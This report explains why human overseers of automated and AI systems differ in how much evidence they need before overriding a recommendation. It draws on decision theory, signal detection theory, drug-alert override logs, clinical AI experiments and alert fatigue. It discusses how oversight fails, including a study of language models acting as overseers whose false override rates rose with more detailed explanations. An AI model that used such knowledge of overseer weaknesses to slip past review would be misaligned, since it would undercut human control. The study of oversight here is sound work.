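# Inconsistent human override thresholds as a hidden failure of AI oversight

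## What an override threshold is

An override threshold is the amount of evidence a person needs before going against an automated system. Suppose two doctors in one hospital order the same drug for similar patients, and the prescribing software warns both that it may interact dangerously with another drug the patient already takes. One doctor cancels the order. The other thinks the interaction is unlikely to matter at this dose, dismisses the warning and prescribes the drug. They may even agree that there is a three in four chance the warning is wrong and still act differently, because only one of them considers those odds high enough to override it.

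Both doctors are overseers. An *overseer* is a person who can accept or reject an automated system's output before it takes effect. The *recommendation* is that output, such as a drug warning, a risk score with advice for a bail judge, or an action proposed by an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks largely on its own). An *override* is a decision against the recommendation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, treats review before an output takes effect as potentially the most consequential kind in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), because a person can still step in before any harm occurs.

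Real overseers often have more than two options. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists correcting an output, flagging a case, passing a decision upward and halting the whole process among the possible interventions. A yes-or-no model omits these options but allows exact definitions.

Gaube and colleagues also describe human oversight as "a control and safety layer" within a larger risk management scheme. In auditing, a *control* is a procedure that an organisation relies on to prevent or detect errors to a known standard. If the two doctors' thresholds differ widely, the hospital cannot predict how many dangerous orders its warnings will stop without knowing which doctor is on duty, even though the ward's average override rate may look normal.

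An overseer's *catch rate* is the share of faulty recommendations they override, and their *false override rate* is the share of sound recommendations they override. Someone who grows more suspicious of everything raises both. *Sensitivity*, or skill, is how well the overseer tells faulty recommendations from sound ones, wherever the threshold lies. A doctor who knows the pharmacology can have both a higher catch rate and a lower false override rate than a colleague, which no change of threshold could achieve.

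### Two directions of override

An override can add caution or remove it, depending on what the system recommended. A drug warning is a safeguard, so a doctor who overrides it removes a protection against possible injury to the patient. When an AI coding agent proposes deleting a folder of old files, an engineer who overrides it adds caution by stopping the deletion. Both settings have the same four possible outcomes, but the consequences are very different.

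| Recommendation and decision | Drug warning against a prescription | AI agent's proposal to delete files |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, overridden (a catch) | The patient gets a suitable drug despite a needless warning | The engineer blocks a harmful deletion |
| Faulty, accepted (a miss) | The patient goes without a suitable drug | The agent deletes files that someone needs |
| Sound, overridden (a false override) | The patient gets a dangerous combination | The engineer blocks a harmless deletion, and work waits |
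| Sound, accepted | The doctor changes a dangerous order | The agent clears out useless files |

With drug warnings, the serious harm comes from false overrides, where a doctor dismisses a correct warning, so doctors who override nine in ten warnings may be lax. With an agent's actions, it comes from misses, where an engineer approves a harmful action. Engineers who reject nine in ten of their agent's proposals are therefore probably vigilant, or the agent's proposals are mostly bad.

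The "may" is needed even for drug warnings, because a doctor who faces mostly needless warnings ought to dismiss most of them. An override that expert reviewers later judge to have been justified is usually called an *appropriate override*. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* covers 157,483 alerts on about two million medication orders, and on average 53 per cent of the overrides were appropriate. The figure was 92 per cent for allergy warnings and 12 per cent for advice about patients' kidney function. A count of overrides alone does not distinguish justified overrides from unjustified ones.

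### The threshold that follows from the costs

How sure should an overseer be before overriding? Decision theory has an answer once someone has put a price on each kind of error. Let C_f be the cost of overriding a sound recommendation and C_m the cost of accepting a faulty one, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the probability, in the overseer's judgement, that the recommendation is faulty. An overseer who overrides is wrong with probability 1 − p, so overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_f. An overseer who accepts is wrong with probability p, so accepting has an expected cost of p × C_m. Overriding is the cheaper choice when

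(1 − p) × C_f < p × C_m

and collecting the terms in p gives

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

The right-hand side is the override threshold, stated as a probability.

Suppose a needless block causes a loss of 1 unit, in the engineer's time, and a harmful deletion causes a loss of 9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.10. If the engineer puts the chance of harm at 15 per cent, the expected loss is 0.85 from blocking and 1.35 from allowing, so the engineer should block the action even though it is probably fine. For the drug warning, suppose dismissing a sound warning causes a loss of 9, through injury, and obeying a needless one causes a loss of 1, through a less suitable prescription. The threshold is then 0.90. If the warning has a 75 per cent chance of being wrong, the doctor who cancelled the order made the choice with the lower expected loss. The doctor who prescribed would have been right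 only if the injury were less than three times as bad as the less suitable prescription.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived this rule for machine classifiers and pointed out that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so multiplying both by ten doesn't change the threshold. Where correct decisions also bring gains, C_f and C_m are the differences in value between the right choice and the wrong one. In Elkan's example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains $20, refusing a legitimate one loses $20 by annoying the customer, approving a legitimate one earns 2 per cent of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On these figures, a clerk who reviews a system's advice to approve should refuse a $50 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 0.23, and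 a $1,000 payment once it passes about 0.04. Even within one job, then, overseers who apply the rule consistently will use different thresholds for different cases.

Medicine has the same formula. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who does not. If we replace "treat" with "override" and "diseased" with "faulty", H becomes C_f, B becomes C_m, and the expression reduces to the one above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two clinical extremes. Doctors may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy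 for a suspicious spot on the lung.

Practising doctors have made little use of the model. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that its thresholds have typically looked implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They think this is partly because the original version left out the decision-maker's values. In one form of their revision, the threshold rises in direct proportion to the weight the decision-maker gives to the harm of treatment. Two well-informed people can then follow the rule correctly and have different thresholds because they weigh that harm differently.

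The EDPS notes that operators may hold back from overriding because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right. That fear raises the operator's own C_f. If the engineer expects blame worth 4 more units for every needless block, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 5/14, or about 0.36, even though the company's losses have not changed.

### Signal detection theory

The cost rule takes the probability p as given. Signal detection theory describes the step before it, in which a person turns imperfect evidence into a decision. Radar researchers and psychologists developed the theory in the early 1950s for problems such as detecting a faint signal in noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to the oversight of AI. They separate sensitivity, how well people can detect errors, from response bias, how readily people report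 an error given the evidence they perceive. Response bias is what this report calls the override threshold. They extend the framework from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones, where someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count correct detections and misses. Earlier, *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* used the theory in two online experiments on people who checked information that an AI had extracted, and Gaube and colleagues credit McBride and colleagues (2014), alongside Langer's group, with treating monitoring as signal detection.

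In the simplest version, everything the overseer notices about a case adds up to one number, the strength of the evidence against the recommendation. The number varies even among sound recommendations, since some of them look odd. The theory assumes that it follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 for sound recommendations and a mean of d′ ("d-prime") for faulty ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for each. So d′ measures sensitivity. At d′ = 0 the two curves coincide and the overseer cannot tell faulty from sound, and as d′ grows they overlap less and less. The overseer overrides whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, k. Writing Φ(x) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x,

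false override rate = 1 − Φ(k)

catch rate = 1 − Φ(k − d′).

Suppose three equally skilled engineers (d′ = 2) each review 1,000 proposals from an AI agent, of which 100 are faulty. A needless block again counts as a loss of 1 and a missed fault as a loss of 9.

| Cut-off k | Faulty proposals caught, of 100 | Sound proposals blocked, of 900 | Overrides in all | Total cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
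| 0 | 98 | 450 | 548 | 470 |
| 1 | 84 | 143 | 227 | 286 |
| 2 | 50 | 20 | 70 | 470 |

The engineer at k = 0 blocks half of the harmless work, and the engineer at k = 2 lets half of the harmful actions through. Their total costs are equal, so comparing them on cost alone would not reveal this difference.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots catch rate against false override rate for every cut-off available to an overseer of given skill. It starts in the bottom left corner, where the overseer overrides nothing, and climbs as the cut-off falls to the top right, where the overseer overrides everything. For d′ = 2, the catch rate is 50 per cent at a false override rate of 2 per cent, 84 per cent at 16 per cent, and 98 per cent at 50 per cent. Each additional catch brings more false overrides as the cut-off falls. Moving it from 2 to 1 gains 34 catches for about 120 extra false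 overrides, while moving it from 1 to 0 gains 14 more for over 300. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) state in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* that a perceiver cannot reduce misses without producing more false alarms. Greater skill loosens this constraint by putting the overseer on a different curve that bows further towards the top left corner. At d′ = 0 the curve is a straight diagonal, and the overseer's decisions are no better than those of a coin weighted to the same override rate.

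The costs pick out one point on the curve. Lynn and colleagues compute the expected value of a cut-off by weighting the payoff of each of the four outcomes by how often that outcome occurs, and the best cut-off is the one at which the sum is largest. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* has the solution as a formula, which in the notation used here becomes

k = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − b)/b) × (C_f/C_m) ].

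Here b is the base rate, the share of recommendations that are faulty, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the engineers b is 0.10 and the costs are 1 and 9, so the bracket equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the best cut-off is k = 1, the cheapest row of the table. (Skill appears in the formula too, so overseers of unequal skill can have different best cut-offs.)

For the doctors, the costs are reversed and the probability threshold is 0.90, with skill still at d′ = 2. If only one warning in ten is needless, the best cut-off is about 3.2, and a doctor who uses it catches only about 12 needless warnings in 100 and overrides almost no sound ones. If nine warnings in ten are needless, the bracket is back to 1 and the best cut-off is 1. The doctor then overrides 77 per cent of all warnings, while still requiring 90 per cent certainty that a warning is wrong before overriding it. The same probability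 threshold can therefore lead to rare or frequent overrides, depending on the base rate. Two doctors who agree about the costs but disagree about how often the software's warnings are needless will need different amounts of evidence from the case in front of them. Lynn and colleagues add that people bring their own expectations to such tasks, and that in experiments they do not easily adjust their cut-offs to the payoffs.

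An investigator who knows which recommendations were faulty can calculate skill (d′) and the threshold (k) from the catch rate and the false override rate. With z as the inverse of Φ, d′ is z(catch rate) − z(false override rate), and k is −z(false override rate). Many papers instead report the threshold as c, its distance from the midpoint between the two curves, which is k − d′/2. If the investigator doesn't know which recommendations were faulty, a log of overrides gives only the overall override rate. That rate depends on the threshold, the skill and the base rate of faulty recommendations together, so d′ and k can't be calculated from it.

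Accuracy scores can also miss changes in how much evidence people require before making a judgement. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a particular theme. One group had no AI help, three groups saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and another could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare a theme present than people without AI did. The group that explored the evidence showed no significant shift. The threshold in this experiment applies to the puzzle and not to the AI's advice, so Benk and Miller did not measure an override threshold.

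To separate threshold from skill, a test also needs errors that are hard enough for some overseers to miss. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models stand in for human overseers and check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught at least 99 per cent of the planted errors on average, regardless of how the recommendation was presented. The most susceptible model's false override rate rose from 58 to 96 per cent as the account of how the recommendation was produced grew more detailed. Chen and colleagues interpret this rise as a shift in threshold, which is plausible but hard to confirm from these two rates. A more suspicious overseer should also catch more errors, but the catch rate had almost no room to rise, so a loss of skill could produce much the same figures.

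## How far overseers of the same system differ

Prescribing software logs every warning and what the prescriber did next, so researchers can measure how far overseers differ. In 2016 the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published a study of 1,717 outpatient prescribers in Boston and their 157,482 responses to warnings. The software issued six kinds of warning: allergies, interactions between drugs, duplicate prescriptions, drugs or doses unsuitable for patients with weak kidneys (renal warnings), drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, and drugs with a preferred substitute on the approved list.

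On average the prescribers overrode 45.2 per cent of the warnings, but about 95 in 100 of them had individual rates anywhere between 13.7 and 76.7 per cent. The researchers call this spread a 95 per cent confidence interval, though that term usually refers to uncertainty about an average. With more than 1,700 prescribers, an interval for the average would run only from about 44 to 46 per cent.

| Warnings | Average override rate | Range covering about 95% of prescribers | Share of total variability due to prescribers |
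|---|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 45.2% | 13.7% to 76.7% | 11% |
| Age-based | 70.2% | 29.1% to 100% | 25.4% |
| Renal | 70% | 29.5% to 100% | 24.2% |

Some prescribers overrode nearly every warning in the last two categories. Of the 238 who received at least ten age-based warnings, 64 (27 per cent) overrode at least nine in ten, and 13 (5 per cent) overrode all of them. Of the 92 who received at least ten renal warnings, 36 (39 per cent) overrode at least nine in ten, and 9 (10 per cent) overrode all of them.

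Prescribers varied most in these two categories, where earlier work had found that overrides were most often inappropriate. The finding that 12 per cent of overrides of kidney advice were appropriate almost certainly comes from the same log, since the two counts of alerts differ by one. So most of the kidney warnings that prescribers dismissed were sound, and whether a patient with weak kidneys benefited from one depended heavily on the prescriber.

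### Why 11 per cent of the variability is a wide range

Differences between prescribers made up only 11 per cent of the overall variability in override decisions, which sounds too little to matter. The figure is small because single yes-or-no decisions vary so much. If a decision comes out as an override with probability p, its variance is p × (1 − p). At the Boston average that gives

0.452 × 0.548 = 0.248.

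The variance between prescribers can be calculated from the published range, which extends 31.5 percentage points either side of the average. In a normal distribution, 95 per cent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation between prescribers is 31.5/1.96, or about 16 points. The variance is 0.16 squared, or 0.026, which is about a tenth of 0.248, close to the published 11 per cent.

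The other nine-tenths of the variation is between warnings handled by the same prescriber, and it reflects the patient, the drug, the wording of the warning and chance. Even someone who knows that a prescriber overrides 61 per cent of warnings will often guess the next decision wrongly.

Over many warnings, though, this variation averages out and the difference between prescribers remains. Suppose each prescriber handles 100 warnings and decides each one independently. The variance within prescribers falls from 0.222 for a single decision to about 0.002 for a rate based on 100 decisions, while the variance between them stays at 0.026. Prescribers then account for more than 90 per cent of the variation in override rates. Knowing who the prescriber is therefore helps a pharmacist little in predicting what will happen to the next order, but it helps a safety manager a great deal in predicting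 how many of that prescriber's next hundred warnings will change a prescription.

### Chance, patients and the prescriber's background

Chance alone makes override rates differ, especially among people who see few warnings. If every prescriber had the same 45 per cent chance of overriding, rates based on ten warnings each would still have a standard deviation of about 16 points, as large as the real spread in Boston. The Boston researchers used random effects models to estimate how far prescribers' underlying rates differ after allowing for the small number of decisions some of them made, so this kind of chance does not explain the range of 13.7 to 76.7 per cent.

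The counts of extreme overriders are raw, but chance alone is unlikely to explain them. If all prescribers had the same 70 per cent chance of overriding a warning, about 15 per cent of those with exactly ten warnings would override at least nine, and fewer than 3 per cent would override all ten. Both shares would be smaller among prescribers with more warnings. The actual shares were 27 per cent overriding at least nine in ten and 5 per cent overriding all for age-based warnings, and 39 and 10 per cent for renal warnings.

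Differences in patients are harder to rule out. A prescriber whose patients have taken a drug safely for years has good reason to dismiss warnings about it, and will override more often than a colleague with the same threshold but newer patients. Data from an emergency department give some idea of how large such effects are. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, doctors overrode 64 per cent of 102,887 alerts, ranging from 57 per cent for the most severely ill patients to 69 per cent for the least ill. On those figures, a doctor who saw only the least ill patients would have an override rate about 12 points higher than one who saw only the most severely ill. The two ends of the Boston range are 63 points apart. However, severity is only one way patients differ, and the Boston prescribers worked in outpatient clinics rather than an emergency department.

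Override rates in the emergency department also differed by seniority. Residents (doctors in specialist training) overrode 64 per cent of alerts and faculty 56 per cent. After adjustment for patients and other factors, the odds of an override were still about a quarter lower for faculty. These are group averages, so they do not measure how much one resident differed from another.

In *Effect of Provider Characteristics on the Responses to Medication-Related Decision Support Alerts*, a companion to the Boston study, Cho, Slight and colleagues (2015) looked for characteristics that predict who overrides warnings. They analysed three years of logs from 478 primary care providers (422 physicians and 56 nurse practitioners). All of them used the same record system with the same warning rules, so differences in software cannot explain differences in their behaviour.

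Six characteristics of the physicians were related to overriding: whether they were still in training, their age, their daily number of patients, their medical school's rank, the rank of the hospital where they trained, and whether they accepted Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In a regression that included all six, physicians in training, those who saw 12 or fewer patients a day and graduates of the five top-ranked schools overrode more. The model explained 30 per cent of the variance in overrides per prescription and 50 per cent in overrides per alert. Cho and colleagues had expected busier physicians to override more. They suggest that less busy physicians may have more time to think about a warning, and that graduates of the top schools may be overconfident.

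Those percentages probably overstate how well a physician's background predicts their threshold, because the rate per prescription rises with the number of alerts a physician sets off as well as the share they override. Physicians in training overrode a slightly smaller share of their alerts than staff physicians did (45 against 49 per cent), and neither the number of patients a day nor the medical school made a significant difference to that share. The oldest physicians overrode the largest share, and the widest gap between age groups was 12 points. It is also unclear what the 50 per cent measures. The paper gives the physicians' average as 0.44 overrides per 100 alerts, which cannot be literally true if they overrode 48 per cent of their alerts.

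Groups differed by only a few points, which leaves most of the 63-point range between individuals unexplained. Cho and colleagues had no data about the patients, though they thought patients were unlikely to explain their findings. They also had no measure of how willing each physician was to accept risk or tolerate uncertainty, the traits most likely to affect an override threshold directly.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

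Two people with the same override rate can still treat the same case differently, because the rate is an average. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein distinguish several kinds of disagreement in their book *Noise* (2021). In *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, a McKinsey Quarterly interview with Kahneman and Sibony, Sibony defines noise as "the unwanted variability in professional judgments". Some of the Boston spread doesn't count as noise, because prescribers with different patients ought to override at different rates. The noise is the variation that would remain if they all saw the same patients.

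The book divides it into parts whose squares add up. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the first division:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

*Level noise* is a difference between people in how severe their judgments are on average. If two doctors see the same 100 warnings and one dismisses 30 while the other dismisses 60, that difference is level noise.

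*Pattern noise* is disagreement about particular cases that remains after accounting for those averages. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review of the medical literature, describes it as an interaction between judge and case. Suppose two doctors each receive the same 50 kidney warnings and 50 allergy warnings. The first dismisses 40 of the kidney warnings and 10 of the allergy warnings, and the second does the opposite. Both override 50 per cent of the warnings, so a manager who compares their rates will find no difference, even though the first doctor dismisses 80 per cent of kidney warnings and the second dismisses 20 per cent.

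*Occasion noise* is variation within one person. A doctor cancels an order after a warning on Monday morning, then dismisses the same warning for an equivalent patient late on Friday, perhaps because of fatigue. The book counts this as a part of pattern noise, and Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) quote its equation:

pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise².

Stable pattern noise is the part that repeats, such as a doctor's lasting distrust of kidney warnings.

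If the doctors are equally skilled and agree on how often the software is wrong, each kind of noise reflects a different variation in their override thresholds. Level noise means one doctor's threshold is higher than the other's for every kind of warning. Stable pattern noise means the gap between their thresholds changes size or direction from one kind of warning to another. Occasion noise means a doctor's own threshold changes over time.

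The overall Boston figure of 11 per cent reflects differences in how strict prescribers are on average. Pattern noise could explain the larger shares for age-based and renal warnings, at 24 to 25 per cent, because a prescriber who is strict about kidneys and lax about age looks average once the categories are pooled. But prescribers could also simply agree more about allergies or interactions than about age and kidneys. A direct test would compare each prescriber's override rates across categories to see whether the same people are strict in all of them.

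Evidence from research assessment suggests that pattern noise can be a bigger problem than differences in average generosity. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings that 12,649 experts gave to 193,128 published biomedical papers. The experts rated each paper good, very good or exceptional and could tag it with qualities such as new finding or technical advance. Differences in the experts' average generosity accounted for 11.5 per cent of the variance in ratings, while differences in how much weight each expert gave to the tagged qualities accounted for 49.5 per cent. The papers and the journals they appeared in accounted for 7 per cent. When Ward and colleagues randomly shuffled the tag data among the ratings, the 49.5 per cent fell to 0.6 per cent, so the flexibility of their model did not create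 the effect.

No automated system had made a recommendation for these experts to accept or reject, so they were not acting as overseers. They also chose which papers to rate, and nearly all of those papers were good, so quality varied little. The ratio of expert effects to paper effects is therefore probably higher than it would be for a mix of sound and faulty recommendations. This problem affects the comparison between level and pattern noise less. That comparison also agrees with slides on judges and criminal cases, hosted by the National Academies, which rank pattern noise as the largest of the three types. If overseers behave the same way, comparing their override rates will miss most of their disagreement.

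### Advice from AI

Drug warnings like those used in Boston come from fixed rules, and doctors have had years to form habits about them. AI advice is newer and more varied. Experiments with AI advice also have an advantage over hospital logs, because researchers can show everyone the same cases and know which recommendations are faulty. Kahneman and Sibony call this kind of exercise a noise audit. In their example in McKinsey Quarterly, an investment firm gave all its analysts the same company accounts, and any two analysts' valuations differed by 44 per cent on average.

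*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 38 intensive care physicians in a realistic mock ward, with a mannequin as the patient, working monitors and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI but that the researchers had written. Two of the six recommendations were deliberately unsafe, with extreme under- or overdoses. The physicians said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

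The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations (the catch rate) and 29 per cent of the safe ones (the false override rate). The paper's abstract gives a higher rejection rate for unsafe recommendations, 92 per cent, because it includes cases where the physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion instead of stopping the AI. Those requests would probably have led to rejections, but nobody in the simulation gave the second opinion.

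Physicians with less than five years of intensive care experience stopped 79 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and more experienced physicians stopped 83 per cent, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups this small. The less experienced physicians asked for help more often, in 70 per cent of cases compared with 28 per cent. Counting those requests, the less experienced group stopped or escalated 94 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and the more experienced group 91 per cent. The nurse also used a script to try to change each physician's mind on one unsafe case, and persuaded two, both junior, to let the unsafe doses go ahead.

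Festor and colleagues report stop rates for groups, not for individual physicians. Their 83 per cent stop rate means that about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations got through. Thirteen physicians may have missed one each, or six may have missed both of theirs while a seventh missed one. The same rate could therefore reflect occasional slips by physicians who are nearly all fairly reliable, or a group in which about one in six let through every unsafe recommendation they saw. Even individual results could not have measured anyone's threshold well, because each physician saw only two unsafe cases.

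Before they saw any AI advice, physicians in the simulation prescribed widely varying doses for identical patients and charts. Those whose doses were furthest from the average were not significantly more likely to accept an unsafe recommendation, so unusual prescribing did not identify the weaker overseers.

The difference between groups is clearer in the diagnosis of ear disease. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, asked three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents to diagnose 100 images of the eardrum. Three months later, the same doctors diagnosed the images again, this time with an AI's diagnosis shown. The AI got the main diagnosis right on 95 of the 100 images. In 499 of the 1,300 pairs of readings, the doctor's first diagnosis had differed from the AI's.

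| When the first diagnosis differed from the AI's | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Accepted the AI's diagnosis | 66% | 84% | 80% |
| Overrode the AI's diagnosis | 34% | 16% | 20% |
| Overrides that ended in a correct diagnosis | 11 of 26 | 14 of 30 | 8 of 48 |

The professors overrode the AI about twice as often as the senior residents. The counts also give a rough estimate of how often each group caught the AI's errors, if the AI is assumed to have been right whenever an override ended in a wrong diagnosis. By this estimate, the professors caught 11 of 13 faulty recommendations and overrode 24 per cent of the sound ones, while the senior residents caught 14 of 19 and overrode 10 per cent. The professors were higher on both measures, as people with a lower override threshold would be. The junior residents caught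 only 8 of 17 and overrode 18 per cent, which is worse than the senior residents on both measures and points to less skill.

These findings all rest on very few people. Yi and colleagues pooled the readings within each group and did not model differences between individual doctors, so one unusually sceptical professor could account for much of the professors' 34 per cent. The direction of the difference between senior and junior doctors also varies between settings. In the emergency department, senior doctors overrode less than their juniors, while in Boston, staff physicians dismissed a slightly larger share of warnings than physicians in training.

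The ear study also contains a likely case of occasion noise. In 33 readings, a doctor who had first made the same correct diagnosis as the AI gave a wrong one the second time, with the AI's answer on the screen. Yi and colleagues attribute these false overrides to variation within the reader over the three months.

Nurses were far less likely to stop faulty advice in the online experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). The 59 nurses and 9 physicians who took part each judged AI recommendations for 21 short fictional cases, and 11 of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16 per cent of the correct ones, or 13 per cent without the 50 decisions that the software did not record and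 Choudhury and colleagues counted as rejections. The results are again pooled, so they don't show whether most participants caught about half of the wrong recommendations or some caught nearly all and others almost none. With 11 wrong recommendations per person, individual results could have given a first indication.

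## Alert fatigue and other shifts within one overseer

An overseer's threshold can also change over time. In hospitals, the usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people who receive many warnings, especially repeated or uninformative ones, pay less attention to them. A fatigued doctor dismisses warnings on less evidence than before, so the override threshold falls. Skill can fall too, because a doctor who doesn't read a warning is unlikely to know whether it is sound.

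Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors reported more alert fatigue on busy ward rounds, on after-hours shifts and late at night. One said that repeated warnings had a "boy who cried wolf" effect. Another paid most attention to warnings of about ten words, and another reasoned that a warning with a "not now" button could not be very important. Bright colours helped only until they became familiar. New doctors picked up the habit of clicking through warnings by watching colleagues. Doctors at the same hospital who received similar warnings differed in how much fatigue they felt.

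### Three accounts of alert fatigue

"Alert fatigue" can refer to several processes. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished cognitive overload from desensitisation in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposes habit as another explanation, in which something on the screen triggers the override with little conscious intention.

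| Account | Why overrides increase | Expected pattern | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | The overseer lacks the time or attention to pick out the useful alerts | More overrides when alerts are numerous or uninformative and the work is complex | Fewer uninformative alerts, simpler work |
| Desensitisation | An alert becomes less noticeable each time it appears | Acceptance of a new alert peaks early and then declines | Retiring old alerts or changing how they look |
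| Habit | The screen triggers a response the overseer has made many times | Each override makes the next one quicker and more likely | Changing the screen or the routine that triggers the response |

Desensitisation and habit both develop through repetition, but they should have different effects on a doctor who accepts an alert ten times in a row. Desensitisation from repeated exposure should make the doctor less responsive, while a habit of accepting should make another acceptance more likely. All three processes can operate in the same person.

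### A test on 112 clinicians

Ancker and colleagues tested the first two accounts on the records of 93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013 these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

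If overload causes alert fatigue, clinicians with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer of them. The researchers measured the amount of work as the number of patients and visits per year, and its complexity mainly as alerts per visit and the number of conditions patients had. They used repeated alerts as a stand-in for uninformative ones, because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand. An alert counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

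With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent, so one more reminder per visit would correspond to an acceptance rate of about 13 per cent. Each five-point increase in the percentage of repeated reminders went with a further 10 per cent drop in the likelihood of acceptance. The number of patients and visits made no difference. Clinicians whose patients had more conditions accepted fewer reminders, but this difference narrowly lost statistical significance after adjustment for the other factors.

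To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked how often 46 clinicians accepted six new reminders each month. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65. The researchers think patients who came late in the season had probably already been vaccinated at another clinic. They concluded that their results fit overload from complex work and repeated alerts rather than desensitisation.

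The evidence for overload is weaker than those effect sizes suggest. The analysis used each clinician's average acceptance rate, so it mostly compared clinicians with one another rather than following one person as the number of reminders rose. A limit on time could also produce much of the effect. A clinician who has time to act on only one reminder per visit will accept one in three when there are three reminders and one in four when there are four. The acceptance rate falls by 25 per cent even if the clinician reads every reminder with equal care. The drug warnings added little evidence, because physicians accepted only 0.2 per cent of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

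An experiment on messages to health care providers gives the overload explanation some independent support. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, each additional message per week reduced a provider's odds of recalling the content of a test message by 41 per cent. Recall differs from acceptance, but a provider who can't remember a message is unlikely to act on it later.

The evidence against desensitisation is also limited. Clinicians in New York typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become less responsive to reminders in general before the six new ones appeared. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) does report a decline, among 178 physicians whose record system alerted them to patients who might join a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7 per cent with each time period, though it was still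 between 30 and 40 per cent after 36 weeks. Ignoring a trial alert does not endanger a patient, so responses to safety warnings may decline more slowly.

### Overriding as a habit

The New York records also contain a pattern that fits the habit account. When clinicians overrode a reminder the first time, they overrode later repeats for the same patient 88 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent when they had first accepted it. For drug warnings the figures were 99.9 and 58 per cent. But a clinician who made a sound judgement about a patient and had no reason to change it would produce the same pattern.

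*Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (Wang, Goh and colleagues, 2022) tested the habit account more directly. A Singapore hospital had built an alert about urinary catheters, which can cause infections if they stay in too long. The alert prompted physicians to order the catheter's removal or give a reason for keeping it, but they could also dismiss it. Nobody had seen the alert before March 2017, so the researchers could track 1,152 physicians from their first exposure, through a total of 66,049 alerts.

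They gave each physician a habit score, H, that started at 0 and changed after every alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H).

Here a is 1 if the physician dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.05, one of the values the researchers used, ten dismissals in a row raise the score to 0.40 and sixty raise it to 0.95.

The physicians dismissed 91 per cent of the alerts. They dismissed 73 per cent of all alerts within three seconds and 13 per cent within one second, which is hardly enough time to read the text. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at the first exposure to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth. Wang and colleagues then compared each physician's decisions with that physician's own decisions at other times, which removes stable differences between physicians. When a physician's habit score was one standard deviation higher, the odds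 of dismissing the next alert were 64 to 81 per cent higher. The association held at every rank from intern to specialist.

Habit is a plausible explanation for these results, but not the only one. The alert's text never changed, so a physician had less need to read it the sixtieth time than the first. The habit score is essentially a running average of past dismissals, so it would also be high for a physician who kept dismissing the alert because a patient needed the catheter for weeks. Wang and colleagues do not claim that habit caused the dismissals.

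### A rise in overrides over 18 months

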